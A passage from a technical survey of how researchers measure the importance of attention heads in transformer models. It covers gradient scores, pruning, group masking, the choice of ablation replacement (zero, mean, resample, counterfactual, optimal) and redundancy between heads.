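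Mozer and Smolensky found that the gradient of the squared error can rank hidden units in the wrong order of importance. They trained a network with two hidden units to switch on when inputs A and B were both on or when all four inputs were off. One unit learned the general rule and accounted for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, while the other handled the single exception. The squared-error gradient ranked the exception unit slightly higher, at 0.033 against 0.029. This gradient shrinks as the error shrinks, and the network's remaining error was largest on the exception because it had learned that last. When they used the absolute error to measure relevance instead, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

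Language models usually train on the negative log-probability of the right answer, which has a similar weakness when the model is confident. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's is $-2 + 12\,\xi_h$. With the head on ($\xi_h = 1$), the difference is 10 and the model is almost certain of the right answer. Based on the gradient, masking the head should raise the loss by about 0.0005 nats. Masking it ($\xi_h = 0$) actually changes the difference to −2 and raises the loss by 2.13 nats, about 4,000 times as much.

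The score is therefore better for choosing which heads to test further than for measuring how much each one matters. When the model gets nearly every test example right with high confidence, a low score is especially weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

### Pruning curves

To test the effect of masking many heads at once, Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads in each model by gradient score and masked them in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest scores. Before ranking, they divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. This puts all layers on the same scale, so a head's rank depends on how it compares with other heads in its layer and not on how much the whole layer matters.

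The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, without a noticeable fall in performance. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. BERT could lose around half of its heads on two other language tasks and 60% when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Reducing every layer to one head at once lowered the performance of both main models, although most layers could individually be reduced to one head.

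Adding up the single-head effects would not have predicted these curves. The 96 changes in the encoder table sum to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, because 71 of the removals raised the score slightly. If effects were additive, masking all of encoder self-attention would produce that gain, but masking 80% of those heads lowered BLEU by about 6 points. The first removals did little damage because the remaining heads still supply most of the same information and later parts of the model can partly offset the loss, but each further removal leaves fewer heads to compensate.

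Michel and colleagues also tried ranking heads by the measured effect of masking each one alone. The gradient score gave better curves, although it is meant as a substitute for these measurements that requires less computation. They don't test why. One likely reason is that most single-head changes in BLEU are too small to distinguish from noise, so the measured order is close to arbitrary for most heads. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) compared both rankings with a third, based on how much each attention weight contributes to the model's decision, and found the third competitive with the gradient score.

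The effect of the ranking method depends on how many heads are removed. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) removed six top-ranked heads from a classifier that detects attempts to hijack a language model through its prompt. They ranked heads by how far each one pushed the final score towards one answer, by how much it contributed to the residual stream, or by both combined. The F1 score, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.015, and no ranking was consistently best.

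#### Changes during training

Pruning affects the score differently early in training. Michel and colleagues trained a smaller German-to-English model, with six layers and eight heads per layer, and repeated the pruning experiment after each pass through the training data. After the first and second passes, the BLEU score fell roughly in proportion to the share of heads masked, so masking 20% of the heads lowered the model's score at that point by about 20%. From the tenth pass onwards, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of the heads masked.

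In this model, the heads started out roughly equally important, and some became dispensable later. Michel and colleagues saw the first signs of this difference after only three passes through the training data.

#### A model with 4,608 heads

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) used the gradient score on OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter language model, because masking each of its 4,608 heads separately for 14 tasks would have taken too much computation. The tasks included commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, with at most five worked examples in each prompt. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were masked.

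Average accuracy can hide large differences between tasks. On two of the tasks, accuracy without worked examples rose after 70% of the heads were removed, and on another it was already low in the intact model. Removing heads reveals little about which ones a model needs for a task it already does poorly. However, Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads only once, at the start, and they note that such a simple procedure probably underestimates how many heads the model could lose.

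They also compared rankings across tasks, which Michel and colleagues had not done. The rankings for every pair of tasks were positively correlated, but some correlations were as low as 0.13, including those between ReCoRD, a reading test, and each of two commonsense tests, COPA and Winogrande. Even so, removing half of the heads using the ReCoRD ranking hardly affected accuracy on the two commonsense tests, although removing 70% reduced it sharply. Moderate pruning may therefore succeed even with a ranking from a different task, which makes it a poor test of whether the ranking is right.

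### Masking random groups of heads

Researchers can also learn about single heads without masking one alone. They mask many random groups of heads, record the performance each time, and use regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the changes.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested group masking mainly on image classifiers. One of these, a ResNet-50, has 22,720 small filters, which they masked in place of heads. They masked random groups of 5% of the filters, 100,000 times, and fitted a linear model for each image to predict the output from which filters were masked. On new random groups of the same size, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs. Predictions made by adding up the effects of masking filters one at a time had a correlation of 0.34.

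One-at-a-time masking measures a filter's effect when everything else is intact, while the regression measures its average effect when a random 5% of the other filters are missing too, as in the test.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, adapted the approach to attention heads and cut the number of runs drastically. Compressed sensing is a set of methods for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all the numbers are close to zero. Bair and colleagues assume that only a few heads matter much for any given task, and that the effects of those few roughly add up. Their procedure is as follows:

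1. Choose a number of runs $M$ and a percentage of heads to mask in each, and draw the groups at random so that every head is masked about equally often.
2. For each group, set the outputs of its heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on a small sample of the task, usually 100 questions.
3. Estimate the effect of every head with a regression that favours effects of exactly zero.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative estimates, mask them together and measure accuracy on the full test set and on unrelated tasks.

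The regression in step 3 is known as the Lasso:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ lists the accuracies from the $M$ runs, $\beta_0$ is the estimated accuracy of the intact model, and $x_j$ is the effect of masking head $j$. The matrix $\Phi$ has a row for each run and a column for each head, with a 1 where the run masked the head and a 0 where it didn't, the reverse of the mask variables. With more heads than runs, countless sets of effects would fit the accuracies perfectly. The last term penalises the total size of the effects, which favours solutions in which few heads have a nonzero effect.

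The encoder results above cast doubt on the assumption that effects add up, since there they plainly did not. But Bair and colleagues mask only a few per cent of the heads in each run, and the pruning curves are still flat at that level. They treat any interactions between heads as noise, and warn that masking too many at once damages the model so much that individual contributions disappear.

### Five heads for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B

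Bair and colleagues mainly use the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They used 100 runs, each with 2% of the heads (about 20) masked. The intact model solved 78.5% of the problems. Masking the five selected heads lowered this by an average of 40.6 percentage points over repeated searches, with a standard deviation of 6.8, but lowered average accuracy on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning by only 1.0 point. Masking five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.99 points, with a standard deviation of 5.82.

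Masking the same five heads also lowered the score on a separate test of plain arithmetic by 60.2 points. Masking just two of the heads that the method tends to find, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points, which is most of the drop on that test. Earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues on arithmetic in this model had singled out both heads and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This agreement is good evidence that the method finds real structure.

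The method worked less well on writing code, where masking five selected heads in the same model lowered the score by 11.7 points. Across the six models in the study, GSM8K scores fell by 22.8 to 60.5 points.

Bair and colleagues compared their method with two slower searches. The simpler one masks each of the 1,024 heads alone and takes the worst five. The other chooses five heads one at a time, repeating the search with the heads already chosen still masked, so it needs 5,120 runs.

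| Search | Runs | Change on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, repeated after each choice | 5,120 | −55.4 |
| One at a time, once | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Random groups | 100 | −48.4 |

The figure for random groups comes from a search that did better than the average of 40.6 points. With 300 runs, the average rose to 52.4. The first two rows show that measuring again after each choice found a more damaging set, so interactions between heads make some difference even among the top five.

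The method also saves fewer runs than the table suggests. Bair and colleagues chose the number of runs and the percentage of heads masked separately for each model and task. They tried several settings and kept the one that selected the heads whose masking reduced performance most on the small sample. They recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 runs, and masking 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 runs, more than masking every head once. The method needs far fewer runs only if good settings for one model or task also work for another, and the best settings for Llama-3.1-8B differed between mathematics, code and rhyming.

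The small loss on general tests is also partly due to how the heads were chosen. The search sometimes returned heads that are important for nearly every task, and Bair and colleagues filtered these out. Masking one of them, head 29 in layer 1, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 77.3 points and the general average by 37.9. The remaining heads are fairly specific to mathematics, but they are not simply the five most important heads for it.

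With so few runs, the method can also confuse one head with another. At 100 runs and 2%, each head is off in about two runs. There are only 4,950 possible pairs of runs for 1,024 heads, so roughly one head in five will share its pair with another, and the regression cannot tell them apart. This may partly explain why 100 runs recovered, on average, only one of the top two heads found by the simpler one-at-a-time search.

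Masking heads in groups can reveal two heads that cover for each other, but only if both are masked in the same run. At these settings, any particular pair has about a 4% chance of being masked together in at least one of the 100 runs. If two heads could fully replace each other on GSM8K, this search would usually miss both, just as masking them one at a time would.

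## What to put in place of the removed output

Masking a head doesn't leave a gap in the sum that forms the layer's output. It puts a vector of zeros where the head's result would have been, and a researcher could put any other vector there instead. With $a_h$ for the replacement, the masked layer computes

$$\text{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big[\,\xi_h\, r_h(x) + (1-\xi_h)\, a_h\,\big]\, W_O^h$$

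The head works normally when $\xi_h = 1$, and later layers receive the replacement $a_h$ instead of the head's output when $\xi_h = 0$. Setting $a_h = 0$ gives the mask that Michel and colleagues used.

Papers still differ in what they put in place of a head's output. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the original mask, which sets the output to zero. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces the output with its average over natural text. Results depend on this choice, but papers often leave it implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes.

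### The main replacements

| Ablation | Replacement $a_h$ | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Only the model and the test data | How well does the model do if the head adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[r_h(X')]$ | A reference dataset to average over | How much does performance depend on the head's output varying with the input? |
| Resample | $r_h(X')$ for a random input $X'$ | The head's outputs on other inputs | How well does the model do if the head responds to the wrong input? |
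| Counterfactual | $r_h(\pi(x))$ | A matched input $\pi(x)$ for every test input $x$ | Does the model need what the head conveys about the difference between $x$ and $\pi(x)$? |
| Optimal | $a_h^*$, the constant with the lowest expected loss | Training a constant for each head | How well can the rest of the model do without any information from the head? |

The difference between the first two rows is easiest to see if one splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, as *Thinking Sparks!* does:

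$$r_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps $\mu_h$ and removes only $\delta_h(x)$, which is the part that carries information about the input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged the head's output over 20,000 prompts, separately for each position in the text. Their prompts differed in length, so at the last positions only the longest prompts would have contributed, and the average would have revealed which prompt the model was reading. They therefore pooled all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They did not replace the head's output at the first position, because every prompt has the same padding token there.

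Counterfactual ablation is the most targeted of the five. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces a head's output with its output on the second. Performance falls if the model relies on that head for information about which politician the prompt names. Replacing the output of a head that only indicates that the answer is a country has little effect, because that output is much the same on both prompts. Zero ablation would damage the answer for either kind of head.

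This precision depends on finding a good match. Ideally the two prompts differ only in the few tokens that matter, since a head's output at each position reflects the tokens around it. Li and Janson point out that this easily fails. "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more token than "Paris is a city in the country of", so everything after "not" shifts by one place, and the replacement for the head's output at "city" in the shorter prompt would come from "a" in the longer one. The matched prompt also depends on the original, so the replacement may still contain useful information about the original prompt.

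### Uniform attention and peak ablation

A researcher can also overwrite a head's attention weights and leave its value vectors alone. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) disables a head by giving each of the $L$ tokens in the input the same weight, $1/L$. The head's result is then the plain average of the value vectors:

$$a_h(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} v_j$$

In a GPT-style model, the average would include only the tokens up to the current position. Either way, the average still depends on the text, so the experiment tests whether the model needs the head to attend to particular tokens. A head could seem dispensable in this test even if the model relies on its averaged values. In the 2019 experiments, disabling a well-chosen head improved BERT on every task, by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. On two tasks, even disabling a random head helped on average.

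*How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) compares uniform attention weights, $1/L$ for each of $L$ tokens, with weights of 0, which make the head's output zero. Setting the weights to 0 in all the heads with diagonal attention patterns, which link each token to itself or its neighbours, made the larger version of BERT stop working on a question-answering test. Giving uniform weights to all the heads with dense patterns, which spread their attention widely, reduced accuracy by less than 10%. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) uses a related method that replaces a head's attention weights with a constant matrix, so only the values still vary with the text.

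In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replace each number in a head's output with its most common value instead of its average, a method called peak ablation. To find that value, they record the number over a dataset, sort the results into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin. They reason that each number has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Most of the numbers cluster symmetrically around zero, so their peak and mean are both close to zero. But some have two peaks, and their mean can fall between them, at a value the model rarely produces.

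Pochinkov and colleagues replaced randomly chosen numbers within heads, rather than whole heads, in four models. The intact Mistral 7B's top guess for the next token was right 60.1% of the time. With half of the numbers replaced, this fell to 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation. Using values from random or generated text gave 18% to 27%. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation did about equally well. With 90% of the numbers replaced in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, zero ablation scored 11.2% and peak ablation 6.4%. One reason peak ablation doesn't always do best could be that combining the most common value of each entry may produce a very uncommon vector.

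### A worked example

Suppose a head outputs $5 + s$, where $s$ is +1 or −1, varying randomly from input to input. The next step subtracts 5 to recover $s$, and the loss is the squared difference between the recovered value and the true $s$. The intact model has a loss of 0.

- **Zero ablation** makes the next step compute $0 - 5 = -5$. The loss is 36 when $s = 1$ and 16 when $s = -1$, so the average is 26.
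- **Resample ablation** inserts $5 + s'$ from another input. Half the time $s'$ happens to equal $s$ and the loss is 0. The other half it has the wrong sign and the loss is 4. The average is 2.
- **Mean ablation** inserts 5, so the next step computes 0 and the loss is always 1.
- **Optimal ablation** also inserts 5, for a loss of 1.

For any constant $a$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(a - 5 - s)^2\big] = (a-5)^2 + 1$$

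Under zero ablation, 1 of the 26 comes from not knowing $s$ and would be there whatever constant replaced the head's output. The other 25 comes from using zero as the constant. A researcher who saw only the 26 would greatly overestimate how much the model relies on the head for information.

Peak ablation does badly here. The two values 4 and 6 are equally common, and choosing either gives a loss of 2. With counterfactual ablation, the loss depends on the matched input. If that input always had the opposite sign, the next step would recover the wrong answer every time and the loss would be 4.

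Mean and optimal ablation coincide when the next step is linear and the loss is a squared error, because the best constant is then always the mean, as Li and Janson show. They can differ when the next step is nonlinear. Suppose a head outputs +1 or −1 at random and the next step squares it. The result is 1 either way, so which value the head outputs doesn't affect the answer. Mean ablation inserts 0, which gives a result of 0 and a loss of 1. Optimal ablation inserts +1 or −1 and has a loss of 0. Resampling also has a loss of 0, so it isn't always harsher than using the mean.

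*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which is about removing single units from a network, derives how far the best constant departs from the mean if one approximates the loss by a quadratic. If a unit outputs $A_s$ on example $s$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to that output, then

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s A_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

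The first term is an average that gives more weight to examples on which the loss is sensitive to the unit, and the second corrects for any overall slope. The formula reduces to the plain mean when the curvatures are equal and there is no overall slope. But the formula holds only near the unit's normal outputs. In the squaring example, the curvature is the same at +1 and −1 and the slope is zero at both, so the formula wrongly gives 0.

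### The off-distribution objection

Training does not make zero a neutral output for a head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary for this reason and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check. Heimersheim and Nanda also see no special meaning in zero, but they consider mean ablation only slightly more principled.

Adding any constant $c$ to a head's value bias and subtracting $c\,W_O^h$ from the layer's output bias $b_O$ doesn't change what the intact model computes. But zeroing the head now leaves $-c\,W_O^h$ behind, just as replacing the head's output with $-c$ would have done in the original model. Every constant replacement is therefore zero ablation in some equivalent version of the same model. Mean, resample and optimal ablation aren't affected by this change, because their replacements shift by $c$ along with the head's output.

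A more general worry is that a replacement can be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything later layers received in training. Those layers may then respond in ways that have nothing to do with losing the head's information. Heimersheim and Nanda write that matched prompts tend to take the model less far off-distribution than zeros or averages do, which they count as a secondary advantage.

Ordinary interventions produce unusual internal states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares natural internal vectors with those produced by three common methods, none of which is zero ablation of heads. The altered vectors were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural vectors were from each other, even where the model's behaviour looked right. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites later work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues,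 who found that inserted values introduce interaction effects that grow as those values get farther from the originals.

Being off-distribution cannot be the whole problem, however, because almost every ablation is off-distribution. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can often be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer. Changing any one component therefore produces a combination that almost never occurs in normal operation, even if the new value is ordinary. Some of these combinations do no harm, because later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way. A normal value can also do a lot of damage. In the worked example, resampling inserts only 4 or 6, which the head often produces, yet the loss is twice that of mean ablation.

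### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson separate the damage from an ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the model would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. This may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream so that later layers produce nonsense.

A classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart shows the difference between removing information and inserting wrong information. If the component's information were missing, a sensible output would give each class a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If a researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong class and the loss is infinite. The original information is gone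 in both cases, so the extra loss comes from the inserted value.

One way to avoid spoofing would be to train the model with dropout on its heads, which randomly sets some of their outputs to zero. The model would then learn to treat zero as a sign that a head has nothing to contribute. But this would produce a different model, and Li and Janson expect dropout to spread each computation over many heads, since any of them might be missing. That would make it harder to find out what individual heads do.

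### Optimal ablation

If the aim is to measure only the effect of deletion, the replacement should contain no information about the input and otherwise disrupt the network as little as possible. Li and Janson call an ablation *total* when the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total, while counterfactual ablation and uniform attention are partial because their replacements depend on the input.

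Write $M(x)$ for the intact model's prediction and $M_h(x, a)$ for its prediction when $a$ replaces the output of head $h$. Optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a_h^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_h(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Li and Janson compute it against the intact model's predictions rather than the correct answers. It is zero when the predictions match and positive otherwise, so a head has a positive effect even if removing it improves the model's answers. The effect is therefore not equivalent to a change in accuracy or in the log-probability of the right answer.

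The proof that no total ablation has a smaller effect takes only a few lines. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss with the constant $a$ in place. By definition, $g(a_h^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$. Now take any total ablation and let $A$ be its replacement, which may be random. Because $A$ is independent of $X$, one can hold $A$ at a particular value $a$ and average over inputs, which gives $g(a)$, and then average over the values of $A$:

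$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A\big[g(A)\big] \ \ge\ g(a_h^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

An average of numbers that are all at least $g(a_h^*)$ can't be smaller than $g(a_h^*)$. The argument requires the replacement $A$ to be independent of the input. Otherwise, fixing $A = a$ would also change which inputs were likely, and the inner average would no longer be $g(a)$. The result therefore doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose effect could be smaller.

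There is no general formula for $a_h^*$, so researchers find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. In GPT-2 small they train 64 numbers per head, because the replacement goes in just before the output projection. A replacement after the projection would have 768 numbers and could write in directions the head can't reach. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains for up to 1,000 steps of 20 examples each and stops early if the validation loss hasn't improved for 150 steps. It minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task rather than the distance from the intact model's predictions, so its constants can differ from those found by minimising that distance. The proof applies to the exact minimum, but a constant from imperfect training can do worse than the mean on new data.

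### How much of the measured effect is deletion?

Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the other name, "John". They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward networks in turn. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in the prompt with random other names and kept the rest. A variant, counterfactual mean ablation, inserts the component's average output over these altered prompts.

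| Ablation | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, substituting a well-chosen constant has just over a tenth of the effect of zero ablation and a third of the effect of mean ablation, though it gives the model no more information about the prompt. Li and Janson attribute all of that difference to spoofing.

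The last column shows that the methods differ in how they rank the heads, not only in scale. It gives the rank correlation, which compares only orderings, between each method and counterfactual ablation. Zero ablation has by far the lowest correlation, at 0.590. Mean ablation does nearly as well as resampling. Optimal ablation does best, but for someone who only wants a ranking, the increase from 0.825 to 0.907 may not justify training a constant for every head.

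Optimal and counterfactual effects are similar for the median component, with a ratio of 88.9%, but the average optimal effect is only about 12% of the average counterfactual effect. A few components with large effects probably dominate the averages. For those components, a trained constant would then avoid most of the damage that even a matched prompt causes. The figures pool heads with feed-forward networks, so some of these components may not be heads.

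The damage from resampling also depends on how closely the prompts match in form. In this dataset they follow several templates, so the replacement output at a given position often comes from an unrelated part of another sentence. On a second task, completing a sentence like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, every prompt has the same form and resampling does relatively little damage.

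### Should importance mean the best achievable performance?

The proof shows that optimal ablation has the smallest effect of any total ablation, but not that the smallest effect is the right measure of importance. Li and Janson use that measure because they start by asking how well the model could have done without the component, and they acknowledge that importance has no precise agreed definition.

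There is a good argument for replacing a head's output with the constant that damages the model's performance least. If two replacements both remove all information about the input and one does more damage, the extra damage can't be due to missing information. If performance still drops a lot with the least damaging constant, that is strong evidence that the model uses something in the head's output that varies with the input, provided that training really found a good constant.

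A small optimal effect is weaker evidence that a head does nothing, because a constant fitted to a narrow task can replace whatever the head contributes equally on every prompt. Suppose a head raises the probability of every name by the same amount on every indirect-object prompt. The model may need this to make a name more likely than "the" or "him". A constant can raise the names' probability just as much, so the optimal effect is zero, and the mean effect probably is too. On a dataset that mixed these prompts with others, the head's output would vary and its effect could be large.

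Training the constant could also bring out abilities that the intact model doesn't use. Because the constant is trained to make the rest of the model perform as well as possible, it might activate a route to the answer that normally stays idle. Li and Janson raise this possibility, but they think a model is unlikely to keep many such spare routes for a complex task because redundancy wastes capacity. That is plausible, but they don't test it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* recounts a dispute over a related method, in which Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the use of a dormant pathway and Wu and colleagues questioned how common the problem is.

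*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which divides weight matrices into smaller pieces, sets the opposite standard. It counts a piece as unimportant on an input only if ablating it by any amount, alone or with other unimportant pieces, leaves the output unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests this with masks trained to do as much damage as possible. If a head always outputs 5 and the next step subtracts 5, the two standards disagree. Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with the same constant, 5, and finds no effect. Under a worst-case standard the head is important, because reducing its output changes the result. A paper that reports only "importance" is therefore ambiguous, since the word could mean supplying information about the input, which this head doesn't do, or being a working part of the model, which it is.

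### Where zero and mean ablation disagree

Most researchers choose between zero and mean ablation. A 2026 experiment by a hobbyist shows how much can depend on that choice. The hobbyist was studying layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and had trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the residual stream as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word, and the hobbyist wanted to find the head that drove it.

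Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57%, while zeroing the head that mattered most for the model's accuracy on the task cut it by 12%. Replacing head 3's output with its average (mean ablation) instead raised the feature's activity by 7%. No head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% under mean ablation, so there was no longer evidence that one head drives this feature.

The feature may depend on head 3's constant contribution, $\mu_h$, and hardly at all on $\delta_h(x)$, which is what the head adds in response to a particular text. In that case zero ablation correctly found that the feature needs the head's output, but the head doesn't supply the information that a word has been repeated. It is also possible that several heads supply this information and any one of them is enough. The study covers one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run. When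 the hobbyist ablated another head, a different feature in the same layer fell by about 30% under both methods, so the methods don't always disagree even in this layer.

Zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar results on Llama-3.1-8B. When Bair and colleagues replaced the outputs of their five mathematics heads with zeros, accuracy fell by 40.6 points on GSM8K and 60.2 points on plain arithmetic. When they used averages instead, it fell by 36.3 and 55.4 points. The differences between the two methods are within the spread between repeated runs. These heads therefore matter under both methods, but because they were selected using zero ablation, the comparison doesn't show that a search with mean ablation would have found the same five.

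*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests when zero and mean ablation agree. It ablates small groups of units, not heads, on tests of grammar. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In Gemma the correlation was 0.766, and in GPT-2 it was 0.541. The average activation in the first group was around 0.0001 or less, so the two ablations inserted almost the same number and their results could hardly have differed. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero. This fits both the disagreement in Gemma and the large gap Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small, but the study used one average for all units, so it doesn't show how large any particular head's average output is. A researcher can check that directly by comparing the length of $\mu_h$ with the typical length of $\delta_h(x)$.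 If $\mu_h$ is close to zero, agreement between the two methods is no extra evidence.

Different replacements can also support the same main conclusion but give different results in detail. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which looks for the heads that models use when they transfer a skill to another language, repeats its mean-ablation tests with zeros. The selected heads still mattered, but some of the results varied more, and the paper describes zeros as harsher.

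### When zero is the right choice

Researchers sometimes replace a head's output with zero because this gives larger differences. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. This is a practical reason to use zero, but the larger differences may come from spoofing rather than from anything the heads do.

Zero ablation is better justified when the question is how to rebuild a behaviour from scratch. Suppose that every test prompt is Python code and that one head always adds the same vector, which marks the text as Python. Mean ablation leaves this vector in place, because it is the head's average output. The ablation therefore changes nothing, and the head is left off the list of necessary parts, even though a model built only from that list would lack something it needs. Zero ablation removes the vector, so the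 head makes the list. Mean ablation is the better choice for studying how the model tells one Python program from another, because it leaves out this head, which plays no part in that.

Deleting a head to make a model smaller is equivalent to replacing its output with zeros. If the replacement is instead a constant that is the same at every position, one can multiply it by $W_O^h$ in advance and add the result to the layer's output bias. The smaller model then keeps the head's average output, or its optimal constant, with almost no extra memory or time.

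## Why masking a useful head may change little

When either of two heads is enough on its own, masking heads one at a time misses both, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example. We can illustrate this by scoring a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and comparing a model that needs only one of two heads, A or B, with a model that needs both.

| | Mask A | Mask B | Mask both | Shapley value of each head |
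|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The answer needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the second model, single masks would make each head look responsible for the whole answer.

The last column comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint result among the players who produced it. To compute them for heads, one removes the heads one after another in every possible order and averages what each head's removal costs. If $c(S)$ is the cost of masking the set of heads $S$, and $P_h^\pi$ is the set of heads already masked when head $h$'s turn comes in order $\pi$, then

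$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{H!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[c\big(P_h^\pi \cup \{h\}\big) - c\big(P_h^\pi\big)\Big]$$

Two heads can be masked in only two orders. If either head suffices, masking the first lowers the score by 0 and masking the second lowers it by 1. Head A goes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value, the average of the two drops, is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. If the answer needs both heads, the first drop is 1 and the second is 0, so A's value is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. Shapley values always add up to the drop from masking everything, which makes them a fair way to divide credit. But A's value is the same whether the model works with either head alone or needs both.

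Joint masking does distinguish the two models. The interaction

$$I(A,B) = c(\{A,B\}) - c(\{A\}) - c(\{B\})$$

is +1 when either head suffices, −1 when the answer needs both, and 0 when the effects simply add up. Measuring it for every pair takes 10,296 joint runs in GPT-2 small and 523,776 in a model with 1,024 heads. Even that would miss three heads of which any one suffices, because masking two of them still costs nothing.

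### Redundancy and self-repair

Masking a useful head may change little because of standing redundancy, meaning that another part of the model was already supplying the same information and continues to do so. In self-repair, by contrast, later parts of the model change their output after the head is masked, which offsets some of the effect.

How redundant two heads look also depends on the measure of performance. Suppose there are two possible answers, and heads A and B each add 5 to the right answer's lead in logits, for a total lead of 10. Masking one head leaves a lead of 5. The right answer's probability falls from 99.995% to 99.3%, and the loss rises by 0.007 nats. Masking both leaves no lead, and the loss rises by 0.69 nats, about 50 times the sum of the two single effects. Measured in logits, the single effects are 5 each and the joint effect is 10, exactly their sum. Masking one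 head barely raises the loss because a lead of 5 still makes the right answer almost certain, not because another part of the model made up for the missing head.

Studies of self-repair therefore usually measure logits, and they compare what each later component contributes before and after the ablation.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

The first clear case came from the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Three of them, called name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. When the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads started copying the name. They called these heads backup name movers because they contributed little to the answer in the intact model.

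A search that masks heads one at a time will miss the backups in the intact model and find them only after the name movers have been removed. As Wang and colleagues point out, the model's apparent structure depends on what the researcher has already removed.

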